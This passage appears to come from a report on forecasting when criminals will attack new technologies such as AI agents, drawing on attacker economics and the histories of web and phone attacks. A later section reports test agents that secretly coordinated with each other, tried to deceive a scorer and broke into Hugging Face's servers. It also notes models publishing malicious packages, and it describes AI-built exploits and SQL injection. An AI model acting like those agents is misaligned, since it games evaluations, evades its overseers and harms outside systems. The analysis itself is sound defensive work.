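Criminologists found a similar pattern in the theft of ordinary goods. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a study for the British Home Office, divides the life of a mass-produced product into innovation, growth, mass marketing and saturation. At first the product is expensive and awkward, few people want it, and thieves leave it alone. Early home video recorders had few films to play, so thieves had little reason to steal them. As a product becomes cheaper, lighter and easier to use, more people want it and thefts accelerate. Theft becomes endemic in the mass-marketing stage. Once nearly everyone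 who wants the product has it, thefts decline, as with pocket calculators, which people can leave on a desk with the door open.

Marcus Felson and Ronald Clarke illustrate this pattern with familiar products but don't give theft rates for each stage. Still, the early half of the pattern agrees with the arguments about density and market share, even though Felson and Clarke were studying quite different crimes.

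The late half probably carries over less well. Thefts of calculators fell because calculators became too cheap to be worth stealing. People who attack computers mostly want what the computer gives access to, such as money or information, and that does not lose value when everyone has a computer. Windows was still the main target long after it had saturated the market. Stolen access to AI models is more like a stolen calculator, since few people would buy it if using a model cost next to nothing. But cheaper models would not give criminals a reason to stop hijacking agents to reach bank accounts.

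Felson and Clarke also list what attracts thieves to an object: it is valuable, easy to move, visible and easy to reach. Value here means value to the thief, so a hit CD is stolen more often than a Beethoven CD at about the same price. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime (2019)* reports that value, visibility and access apply to cybercrime almost unchanged. Weight is harder to apply, though a very large file can also be slow to steal.

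### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A gang runs a fraud that earns $50,000 a month after costs. It could also develop and run an attack on AI agents for $50,000 a month, however many agents there were. The attack would gross $500,000 a month if every user had such an agent, and proportionally less if fewer did.

If the gang has people to spare, it can run the new attack alongside the old fraud. The attack then only has to cover its own cost of $50,000. It grosses $500,000 times the share, so it breaks even at a share of 10 percent. If the gang has to give up the old fraud, the attack must also replace the $50,000 the fraud was earning, so it has to gross $100,000, which takes a share of 20 percent. O'Donnell's equation covers this second case, because his criminal attacks either Windows or the Mac. Gangs with spare capacity will attack earlier than his threshold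 suggests.

Suppose 2.5 percent of users have such agents today and the share doubles every six months. The share reaches 10 percent in 12 months and 20 percent in 18. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Pays as an addition | Pays as a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months |
| The attack grosses half as much | 18 months | 24 months |
| The share today is 1.25 percent | 18 months | 24 months |
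| The old fraud earns $150,000 a month | 12 months | 24 months |
| The share doubles every 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

While the share is doubling at a steady rate, an error of a factor of two in the takings or the starting share moves the date by one doubling time, here six months. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole forecast in proportion. Mistakes about the Mac mattered so much because its share grew slowly. Figures from the research firm Gartner, quoted by TUAW, show the Mac's share of sales growing from 7.4 percent in early 2009 to 9.7 percent in late 2010. At that pace, the share would have taken about four years to grow from a threshold of 9.1 percent to one of 16.7 percent. If agents spread quickly, a forecaster can be quite wrong about the threshold and still get the date nearly right.

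The attack would be profitable from these dates. Gangs may take longer to notice or switch, and the cost of attacking may fall in the meantime.

### Five factors to rate

Precise figures for attackers' revenue and costs are rarely available for a new class of attack, but a forecaster can usually judge whether each of five factors favours the attacker.

| Factor | What to find out | What would bring attacks forward |
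|---|---|---|
| Payoff | What one success is worth to the attacker | The target gives access to money, or to goods that criminals already trade |
| Cash-out route | How access becomes money, and how often a bank or company can block or reverse it | Criminals already use the same route for other crimes |
| Density of viable targets | What fraction of the people or systems reached would yield a profit | Many users rely on one product or shared component |
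| Cost to build | The fixed cost of the attack and the extra cost per target | Tools are on sale, and each extra target costs almost nothing |
| Older methods | Whether an existing attack wins the same prize for less | Existing attacks can't reach the prize, or have stopped working |

Payoff, density and the cash-out route multiply one another, so adding up the five scores would be a mistake. If any of the three is close to zero, good scores on the others don't help. Ransomware had a large potential payoff and plenty of victims for years before criminals had a safe way to collect, and Flashback infected over 600,000 machines but apparently earned nothing. The attack also has to earn back the cost to build it.

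An older method can raise that threshold even when the new attack works perfectly. A criminal who can read a company's mail by tricking an employee into giving up a password has reason to hijack the company's AI agent only if that is cheaper or more reliable. In the worked example, having to replace the old fraud doubled the threshold from 10 to 20 percent.

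## Estimate how long attackers keep to their old methods

Attackers often don't use a new attack as soon as it becomes profitable. They need time to learn how the target works, and they have little reason to build new methods while their old ones still earn enough. Researchers have measured both delays for ordinary software, though mostly on data from before 2014. AI tools now make attacks cheaper to build, so a forecaster has to judge how much of those delays remains.

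### The honeymoon after a release

Users report most of a program's bugs soon after its release, before anyone has fixed the obvious ones. If security flaws followed the same pattern, attackers would have the easiest time in the first weeks. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 700 releases of 38 popular packages, among them Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. The study used more than 30,000 flaws made public between January 1999 and January 2008, and counted a flaw only if someone had demonstrated a practical exploit for it.

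They called the time from a release to its first such flaw the honeymoon period, and compared it with the time from the first flaw to the second:

honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first flaw) / (days from first flaw to second)

If the first flaw becomes public after 90 days and the second 60 days later, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. A ratio above 1 counts as a positive honeymoon, and 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 percent, had one. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, and individual honeymoons ranged from one day to over three years. The median ratio was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases alone.

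If flaws came to light at random and at a steady rate, about half of all releases would have a positive honeymoon and the median ratio would be about 1. The 62 percent figure is therefore a moderate effect with many exceptions, and the claim that new software "overwhelmingly" enjoys a honeymoon is too strong. But the effect is still the opposite of the pattern in bug reports, where the first problems come fastest.

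Clark and colleagues explain the honeymoon by familiarity. People seem to need time to learn a program, and once they know it they find further flaws faster. If the program's weakness determined how quickly flaws were found, the first would appear sooner than the second, because a program is at its weakest on the day of release. The best evidence comes from reused code. In 77 percent of cases, the first flaw in a release also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unnoticed through at least one previous release and can't have been easy to spot. The honeymoon ratio was about half as high when the first flaw was in old code as when it was new. Some releases had no honeymoon because they shipped with a flaw that was already public. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, several viruses written for Windows XP could already infect it.

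Researchers found 28 flaws in Windows XP during its first year. They found 119 in XP during the first year of its successor, Vista, when XP was about six years old. More people were probably hunting for flaws by then, so familiarity with XP may not explain the whole rise.

Finding one flaw may also teach people how to find similar ones, or give them tools they can reuse. A third possibility is that a published flaw attracts other attackers, like blood in the water. *Blood in the Water*, a companion paper by Sandy Clark, Matt Blaze and Jonathan Smith, asks whether honeymoons exist outside software.

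The finding on reused code matters most for a forecast about AI. A company's new assistant may run on an old web server and packages that attackers have studied for years. Those parts are likely to have a short honeymoon, however new the model is. Attacks that work only on the model itself benefit more from unfamiliarity.

The study records when flaws were disclosed, though, not when criminals used them, so the 110 days lead up to the "demonstrated" stage of maturity. The data leave out flaws that criminals found and kept quiet about, and criminals never use most of the flaws that are included. The 38 packages were also among the most popular of their time, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a product with few users goes unexamined.

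### Why attackers put off building new exploits

By one count, mass attackers have used about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains this with an attacker who builds a new exploit only when the old ones stop earning enough. Writing an exploit has a high fixed cost, and maintaining an old one costs very little. Revenue from an old exploit shrinks gradually as owners patch their machines, and it can take more than six months for 90 percent of them to do so. The attacker therefore does best to wait and then switch in one step.

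In slightly simplified notation, the best time to switch is

T* = (1/δ) × log [ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M ]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from one machine, and M is the number of extra machines the new exploit would open up. Owners patch at rate λ. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less the attacker values money that comes later.

In the formula, C/r is the number of machines whose revenue would cover the cost of the new exploit. The second term subtracts the extra machines. Each counts as less than one because owners will patch it and because later revenue is worth less. The larger the remaining shortfall, the longer the attacker waits, and when the shortfall is one machine, the wait is zero. An attacker who pays nothing for new exploits would use every flaw immediately, as much security advice assumes.

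Suppose an exploit costs $30,000, a machine brings in $3, and λ and δ are both 1 percent a day. If the exploit opens up 1,000 extra machines, the attacker waits about 916 days. At a tenth of the cost, the wait falls only to 621 days. But if the exploit opens up 5,000 extra machines, the same cut in cost reduces the wait from about 892 days to zero. Cheaper exploits therefore shorten the wait most when the new attack reaches many victims whom the old one can't, as can happen with a fast-growing technology.

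These day counts shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody can observe a criminal's discount rate, and halving δ roughly doubles the wait. Allodi and colleagues conclude only that, at discount rates common in economics, the wait would be at least 100 to 400 days.

### Symantec's record of repeated attacks

To test the model, they used data collected in July 2013 on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million machines, over up to three years. Since they couldn't see when attackers decided to switch, they looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first.

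The data mostly matched the model's prediction. In pairs of attacks, about 800 days had to separate the two before the second was as likely to target a new flaw as the old one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent of pairs used the same exploit. The model also predicts that attackers won't bother to build two exploits for the same version of a program, since the second would reach no additional machines. The one clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two flaws. The published exploit for one was nearly a copy of the other with different variable names, so the exception fits the model because the second exploit took almost no work to make.

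The evidence has several weak points. For server software, the data didn't clearly show the predicted pattern. The regression explains only about 10 percent of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Attackers may also keep to old exploits because few people can write good exploits, which would produce much the same data even if no attacker were work-averse. Allodi and colleagues think this is less likely, because several sellers compete in the criminal markets. Their data end by 2013, come from one company's customers and cover only mass attackers.

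Luca Allodi also studied the sellers, by joining a Russian criminal market for *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018). Sellers there typically replaced an exploit after six months, and the slowest took about two years. An exploit sold by itself cost about $3,000 on average, while renting a kit of ready-made exploits for three weeks cost about $700. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a mass scale halved.

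His figures also help date the "traded" stage. The median exploit sold by itself reached the market 75 days after the flaw became public, and the median exploit in a kit after 294 days. These were flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle products, which criminals knew well and could already make money from attacking. Exploits for a new kind of target would probably take longer to reach the market.

Adding the full 800 days to the date when a new attack becomes profitable would count some of the delay twice. Much of that time is the wait for a new exploit to become worth its cost, which an entry threshold already includes. A forecaster needs to add only the time attackers take to notice the opportunity, build the attack and sell it. Evidence from the market Allodi studied suggests this takes two to ten months for familiar software.

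### Faster exploitation of new flaws

Attackers seem to wait far less in more recent figures. Google's threat researchers measured an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the mean had fallen to an estimated minus seven days, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, which means that attackers were on average using a flaw a week before its maker released a patch.

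That doesn't contradict the work-averse model, because it covers only flaws that somebody exploited and dates only the first use. A few flaws that spies used for months before a patch can pull the mean below zero. The 800 days are how long the mass of attackers took to move on from an old flaw. A spy may use a new flaw before the patch comes out while thousands of criminals keep using one from two years earlier.

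The fall isn't good evidence about AI either. Much of it came before models could write working exploits, and Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, does not attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI. He writes that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and systemic failures. Criminals have also become faster by dividing the work. In 2022, a gang that broke into a network took a median of more than eight hours to hand it over to a second gang. In 2025 it took 22 seconds, often because the first gang had already installed the second gang's tools.

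### What a working exploit costs with AI

The cost of building an exploit has fallen sharply since then. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* collects figures that Anthropic published in April 2026 about its Claude Mythos Preview model. Starting from a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the model built a working chain of exploits in about a day for under $2,000. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in roughly 1,000 attempts, which cost under $20,000 in total. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

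Vauda puts the cost at $20 per attempt and argues that what matters now is how many attempts an attacker can afford. But the fixed cost in the work-averse model is the cost of a success, which for the OpenBSD flaw is closer to $20,000 than $20. One company also offers up to $7 million for a full exploit chain that takes over an iPhone, which suggests that the hardest exploits are still scarce.

Criminals also can't use every model at these prices. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no provider to refuse a request, but they were less capable. In a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in, while leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed all 41 attempts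 at the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models succeeded in 20 of 41. The gap is closing, though. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on a test of exploit development, up from its predecessor's 24.4. The best models scored in the mid-seventies. So criminals who rely on open-weight models probably get cheap exploits some months later than the figures for the leading models suggest.

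Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that human labour was the main limit on attacks before AI. There were always more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, they say, and many companies neglected security because nobody found them worth attacking. In Britain, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If AI does more of the work, these companies become worth attacking too. This argument is based on incentives, not a count of attacks. It implies that attackers will find new technology worth attacking sooner, but also old, badly defended systems they had ignored. Attacks on AI systems could therefore increase without becoming a larger share of all attacks.

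### Smart contracts as a test of cheap attacks

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. Their code is public and a successful attacker takes the money directly, so researchers can compare what an AI agent would earn from attacks with what it costs to run. They test the attacks on a simulated copy of the blockchain so that nobody loses money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic, first tested models on 34 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Together, three models broke into 19 of them and took $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that, so the total depends heavily on which contracts happened to be in the test. It also can't show that such attacks would be profitable, because these contracts were already known to be vulnerable.

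They therefore tried contracts with no known flaw. On 3 October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts, at an average cost of $1.22 a run and $3,476 in total. It found two new flaws worth $3,694 together, for an average profit of $109 per flaw.

By the density rule for viable targets, the search was only narrowly profitable. At these prices, one contract in about 1,514 has to be vulnerable for the search to break even, and the agent succeeded on one in about 1,425. With one success instead of two, it would have lost money. Choosing the targets also mattered. Xiao and colleagues narrowed 9.4 million contracts to those with public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 that an attacker could get out. Running the agent on all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million.

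Two things suggest the result is still useful. The number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers bill for) needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models, so the same search should quickly become cheaper. And four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, so someone already considered that amount worth stealing.

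A later test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows higher earnings but is weaker evidence of profit. It gave agents 200 real past attacks to repeat and told them which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, which spared them the expensive search. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, scored 43.7 percent and made $57.4 million in simulated profit at $2.39 a case. The cheapest, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, cost 11 cents a case but scored only 3.6 percent. The cost of an attempt has clearly fallen sharply, but nobody has yet measured well how much the cost of a dependable profit has fallen.

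### The worked example at a tenth of the cost

The size of the fall is uncertain, but a forecaster can calculate the effect of a given fall. In the earlier example, a gang's attack on AI agents cost $50,000 a month and would gross $500,000 a month if every user had an agent. If the gang added the attack to its old fraud, it started to pay when 10 percent of users had agents. If the attack replaced the old fraud, it started to pay at 20 percent.

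Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the attack to $5,000. An attacker who adds it to the existing fraud has to gross only $5,000 from it, which takes a share of 1 percent. If the attack replaces the fraud, it also has to make up the fraud's $50,000, so it has to gross $55,000, which takes 11 percent. In the table, the starting share is still 2.5 percent and the doubling time is still six months.

| Monthly cost of new attack | Monthly profit from old fraud | Pays as an addition | Pays as a replacement |
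|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | At 10 percent, in 12 months | At 20 percent, in 18 months |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | At 1 percent, already | At 11 percent, in 13 months |
| Nothing | $50,000 | From the first user | At 10 percent, in 12 months |
| $5,000 | $100,000 | At 1 percent, already | At 21 percent, in 18 months |

The cheaper attack is already worth running for a gang with people to spare. A gang that has to give up its fraud to run it would switch only about five months sooner, and even a free attack wouldn't be worth the switch for another year, because the gang would lose the income from its old method. In the last row, AI also doubles what the old fraud earns, which returns the switch to its original date.

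AI may also change which of the two cases applies. If AI agents do the work, a gang that is short of people can keep its old fraud and add the new attack, so its threshold falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. A forecaster should therefore look for gangs running more kinds of attack at once, which would show that labour no longer limits them.

### Attackers who don't want money

All of these calculations assume that attackers want a profit, but some don't. The clearest recent case was in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

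OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in the system they installed software packages from, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way.

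So the agents looked for a way to deceive the scorer. Some searched for Hugging Face login credentials so they could look there for data from other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was secondary. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to get around, so the scorer would have accepted the calculated flags.

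Nobody was going to make money from this attack. Vauda points out that there was no ransom and no buyer, and that the agent only simulated potentially destructive commands. Hugging Face's record of the attack lists 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. A criminal paying for skilled labour would probably have stopped much earlier.

The work-averse model can describe some of this afterwards. The agents had an easy method, and they developed harder ones because they thought the easy one would no longer get them a pass. The model also allows for rewards other than money, such as status on a hacker forum. But estimates of market share, revenue or cash-out routes would not have led anyone to expect an attack on Hugging Face that week.

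The case is limited evidence because it happened inside one company's test, with the usual safety filters turned off. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine. Such events seem to be rare per run, though not unique. Vauda reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model published malicious software packages that about fifteen real systems downloaded within an hour.

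An entry threshold therefore doesn't help forecast attacks by spies or by AI agents that pursue a goal their operators didn't intend. For both, a forecaster needs a separate estimate, which should start from who can reach the target and what they might want from it.

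## Date the attacks on the web and on mobile phones

The web and the mobile phone both spread from a few enthusiasts to most of the population, and both have been around long enough that we can date the attacks on them stage by stage. On the web, criminals took about nine years to turn a published flaw into large-scale theft. On phones, the attack that experts had warned of mostly did not appear, and criminals made money in other ways.

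### Vandals on the early web

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, put the web's software in the public domain on 30 April 1993 (*Twenty years of a free, open web*, 2013). By late 1993 CERN knew of just over 500 web servers. An attacker who broke into one would have found little worth selling, but could have changed what visitors saw.

Volunteers at the website Attrition.org archived examples of defacement, in which attackers alter a site's pages. AP's *AS hacking increases, a Web site gives up tracking them* (2001) gives yearly counts of five in 1995, 20 in 1996 and 5,822 in 2000. On 17 August 1996 somebody replaced the US Justice Department's home page in protest at plans to regulate the internet, the hacker magazine 2600 (1996) reported. The new page labelled Adolf Hitler as attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Deface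 Web Site of U.S. Justice Department*. Somebody defaced the CIA's site a month later. In the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Shuts Internet Site After Hacker Breaks In, Defaces It*, a spokesman admitted the attack was embarrassing but said it did only minimal damage.

The University of Arkansas' *Hacktivism* describes a researcher's review of two archives, which found that most defacements simply announced the hacker's online name. These vandals were after standing rather than protest, and they got it at once. A forecaster therefore has to decide what counts as gain before dating the stage when attacks are repeated for gain. If standing counts, defacement reached that stage by 1996, three years after the web's release. If only money counts, these cases don't reach it.

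The counts are also hard to read as a trend. Attrition's staff started their archive in January 1999 and copied earlier cases from other collections, as they recall in *Web Page Defacement Mirror Re-Opened* (2021). They included only incidents reported to them, sometimes by the hackers themselves. One critic told AP that the archive encouraged more attacks by giving the media easy access to the results. The number of websites was also growing fast, so the rise from 20 to 5,822 doesn't mean that the average site had become 290 times as likely to be defaced.

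### How SQL injection works

Many websites keep their information in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. The programmer writes most of each command in advance, and the website fills in the rest with whatever the visitor types. An attacker can therefore type something that changes the command.

A hacker called rain.forest.puppy published the method in the online magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* explains it using a phone directory that finds a name from a number. The website's command ends with `WHERE phone=`, followed by whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types 5551212 gets the matching name. Typing `select * from table1` after the number adds a second command, which requests everything in a different table that might hold passwords or card numbers. The database runs both commands because nothing in the line marks which words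 came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

Where the website expects text, it puts quotation marks around the entry. The attacker types a closing quotation mark so that the database treats what follows as a command, then adds two dashes to make the database ignore the rest of the line.

To prevent the attack, Rain.forest.puppy also advised programmers to check that visitors had entered a number where one was expected, double any quotation marks that visitors typed and, best of all, keep visitors' text out of raw commands. He had tested only Microsoft's database, and by his account Microsoft replied that what he had found was not a problem.

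On the "cost to build" factor, criminals seemed able to use SQL injection from the first day. An attack took a web browser and a few typed words, and the instructions were free. Other factors must have caused the long delay before criminals used it.

### From a published flaw to 130 million cards

On 3 February 2000 the Phrack author posted *How I hacked PacketStorm*, an account of using the attack to break into a security website through its discussion forum. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2003) said in a complaint against the clothing company Guess that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997, and that reports of successful attacks began in 2000.

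In February 2002, more than three years after the Phrack article, a young programmer named Jacks used SQL injection to read customers' card numbers on the website of Guess, a well-known retailer. He was not trying to steal them, and he counted more than 200,000 exposed cards, according to SecurityFocus' *FTC probes PetCo.com security hole* (2003). He later found a similar hole at the pet-supplies chain PetCo, and then cooperated with the company and with the FTC's investigators. PetCo said it had found no evidence that anybody had used the hole before him.

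Thieves were already stealing from online shops by then, using other methods. In March 2001 the FBI warned that gangs in Russia and Ukraine had taken more than a million card numbers from over 40 online businesses by exploiting known Windows flaws that the owners had not patched. Criminals were therefore stealing from websites repeatedly within eight years of the web's release. They had little need for SQL injection while the older flaws still worked, as the work-averse model would predict.

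Selling the cards also became easier. Forums where thieves traded card numbers in bulk emerged in the early 2000s, and US agents shut down a large one, Shadowcrew, in October 2004. Albert Gonzalez, one of its leading members, went on to lead the biggest card thefts of the decade. Out-Law News reported that he and ten others faced charges in 2008 of stealing more than 40 million card numbers from the retailer TJX and eight other chains. The gang mostly got in through the shops' badly protected wireless networks.

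The thieves then turned to SQL injection. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment dates the attack on the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven from about August 2007, and the one on Heartland Payment Systems from about 26 December 2007, nine years after the Phrack article. Heartland processed millions of card payments a day. The thieves used SQL injection to get into its corporate network, then put spying software on its payment system. They stole more than 130 million card numbers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged International Hacker Indicted for Massive Attack* (2009). These were only charges at the time, but Gonzalez later pleaded guilty.

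*A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) quotes 2008 prices of 10 cents to $25 for a stolen card number. At 10 cents each, the 200,000 cards at Guess would have brought $20,000 and Heartland's 130 million would have brought $13 million. Selling 130 million cards would have lowered the price, but the comparison shows why it was worth spending months on a payment processor but not on a clothing shop.

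Mass attacks came at nearly the same time. During 2008, criminals ran programs that used search engines to find vulnerable pages and automatically injected text into them, hundreds of thousands at a time. The text sent visitors to sites that tried to infect their computers. Because these attackers could use any site with visitors, not just one with a database full of card numbers, a much larger share of sites became worth attacking.

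### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting also relies on a website passing on what a stranger typed. When a forum shows a visitor's message to another reader, it may also send a small program hidden in the message. The reader's browser runs the program as if the forum's owner had written it. It can then copy what the reader types or hijack the reader's account.

Cross-site scripting existed before it had a name. On 16 January 2000 a group of Microsoft security engineers suggested several names, including "Synthesized Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting", and they agreed on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day, according to one of them in Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). CERT (2000), a US centre that coordinates responses to security problems, published its warning on 2 February. The same day, in *Cross Site Scripting security issue*, Slemko (2000) told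 users of the Apache web server that the name wasn't entirely accurate. But in *myspace hack* (2005), on the WebApp Sec mailing list, a security manager remembered the same problem on web forums from around 1996. Searching for the name would therefore date the attack about four years too late. It is easy to make the same mistake with attacks on AI, because their names are still changing.

A month after the warning, Microsoft had no reports of anybody exploiting cross-site scripting (XSS), according to *Cross-Site Scripting Attack Exposes User Data* (Helm, 2000). In 2002 a hacker named Stephen Watt mocked it on stage at the Defcon conference. In *We Used To Laugh At XSS*, Sutton (2009) wrote that Watt had been right at the time, because attackers weren't doing anything meaningful with XSS, but that this had since changed. Watt later wrote a program that Gonzalez's gang used to capture card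 data. The best-known early attack came in October 2005, when a young man, for fun, used a script on the social network MySpace to make more than a million people list him as a friend.

| Attack | Demonstrated | Seen in use | Repeated for gain | Years from the web's release to gain | Years from demonstration to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defacement | By 1995 | By 1995 | By 1996, for attention | Up to 3 | Up to 1 |
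| SQL injection | December 1998 | February 2000 | By late 2007, for money | Up to 14 | Up to 9 |
| Cross-site scripting | By February 2000, perhaps by 1996 | By October 2005 | By 2009 | Up to 16 | Up to 9, or 13 from 1996 |

The "repeated for gain" dates for SQL injection and cross-site scripting are the least certain in the table. Companies rarely announced how thieves had got in, and the record improved only when prosecutors published their cases, so the true dates could easily be earlier. The nine-year lag is best read as an upper limit.

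Both flaws persist, although their fixes have been known since the first warnings. TechRadar reported that many organisations are still vulnerable to SQL injection. Microsoft (2025) dealt with over 970 cases of cross-site scripting in its own products and services between January 2024 and mid-2025. People reported these flaws and Microsoft fixed them, so the count doesn't measure how often attackers succeeded, but it shows that a well-understood flaw can keep appearing in new software for 25 years.

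### The phone worm that experts expected

*Mobile Malware Madness, and How to Cap the Mad Hatters* (2011) names Cabir, from 2004, as probably the first worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) that could infect mobile phones. Cabir ran on Symbian, then the most common smartphone system, and spread between nearby phones over Bluetooth. The owner had to accept the file before it would install. Cabir earned its makers nothing and served mainly to show that a phone worm was possible.

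Computer worms had caused expensive outbreaks in the preceding years, so many people expected phone worms to do the same. In 2009 the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that a worm spreading by picture message could reach every vulnerable phone within hours. They concluded that this had not happened only because no single operating system was common enough, and predicted that such worms would become a serious threat once one system passed a certain market share.

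Android's share of smartphone sales rose from 3.5 percent in the third quarter of 2009 to 25.5 percent a year later, according to *A Survey on Security for Mobile Devices* (La Polla et al., 2013). Android later ran most of the world's smartphones. The major worm that was expected to spread by picture message never appeared.

The calculation assumed that phones would keep accepting programs the way Symbian phones did, but Apple and Google changed that. iPhone owners could install apps only from Apple's store, where staff reviewed each one before release. Android owners could install apps from elsewhere, but only after a warning, and Google could remotely remove a known malicious app from phones. Apps on both systems also had limited access to one another. A program could no longer spread from phone to phone by message unless each owner deliberately installed it.

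The iPhone's early record supports this explanation. Felt and colleagues found four pieces of iPhone malware up to June 2011, all from a single month in 2009. Each spread through the same back door in "jailbroken" phones, whose owners had broken Apple's restrictions to install what they liked. One changed the wallpaper, and another locked the screen and demanded 5 euros. The worms spread only between iPhones without the normal protection.

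The forecast was partly right. From late 2020, an Android trojan called FluBot spread through Europe and beyond by sending links to each victim's contacts, until police took over its servers in 2022. But it came 16 years after Cabir, still depended on people installing an app from outside the official store, and was built to steal from bank accounts.

### Charging the victim's phone bill

*Dissecting Android Malware* (Zhou and Jiang, 2012) dates the first Android trojan in the wild, FakePlayer, to August 2010. It posed as a film player and sent text messages to premium-rate numbers in Russia. *Android Malware is on the Rise* (Armstrong and Maslennikov, 2011) reports that FakePlayer's makers found victims by manipulating search results.

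A premium-rate text costs the sender up to several dollars. The phone company adds the charge to the bill and passes part of it to whoever holds the number. A thief who holds the number doesn't need a stolen card or a buyer, and the victim may notice nothing until the bill arrives. Criminals had already used infected computers with dial-up modems to call premium-rate numbers in the 1990s and early 2000s, and Android let them make money the same way on phones.

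Felt and colleagues examined all 46 pieces of malware that they could confirm on the iPhone, Symbian and Android between January 2009 and June 2011. They left out researchers' demonstrations, so the collection is evidence of actual use. Twenty-four pieces made premium-rate calls or sent premium-rate texts, 28 collected information about the user, eight sent advertising by text, and four stole logins. Six seem to have been written only for amusement. Some pieces are counted more than once because they did several of these things.

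The 28 pieces of malware that collected information are weaker evidence of profit, because Felt and colleagues could only suppose that the makers sold it. Legitimate apps that both collected such data and showed advertisements earned $1.90 to $9.50 per user a month, so the data alone was probably worth less than a few premium texts. Amusement was already a minority motive about five years after Cabir.

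Zhou and Jiang collected a much larger set of 1,260 Android samples, found between August 2010 and October 2011, and sorted them into 49 families. Of these samples, 45.3 percent could send texts or make calls in the background. Only 4.4 percent had premium-rate numbers written into them, but other families could receive the numbers later from the attacker's server. Some trojans answered the confirmation message that certain countries required and hid it from the phone's owner.

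These programs took little work to make. In 86 percent of samples, the attacker had added malicious code to a legitimate app and uploaded it again. Over a third contained a published method of taking full control of the phone. Hobbyists had worked out many of those methods to customise their own phones, and criminals copied the first ones exactly, including the file names. Each method worked only on particular versions of Android, so a phone with the latest update was usually safe from the older ones.

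The table applies the five factors to Cabir and to the texting trojans.

| Factor | Phone worm, 2004 | Premium-text trojan, 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Attention for its makers | Up to several dollars a message |
| Cash-out route | Cabir had none | The phone company collects the money |
| Density of viable targets | Few people owned smartphones | Android had a quarter of smartphone sales |
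| Cost to build | New code for an unfamiliar system | A copied app, often with a free exploit |
| Older methods | Fraud on PCs paid better | The fraud itself was the old method |

The clearest sign that the way attackers made money mattered is that every texting trojan in the survey ran on Android or Symbian, where apps could send texts without the owner's approval of each one. An iPhone app could not send a text until the owner approved it. Felt and colleagues thought this might partly explain why the iPhone had so little malware. Apple's review of apps is the other possible explanation, and their data can't separate the two.

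Researchers recommended that Android ask users before sending a premium-rate text. They found that this would inconvenience almost nobody, because only six of 956 harmless apps would trigger the question. Google added such a warning in late 2012. A single confirmation step can make a whole class of attack unprofitable, so changes like this are worth looking for when forecasting attacks on a new product.

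### How many phones had malware

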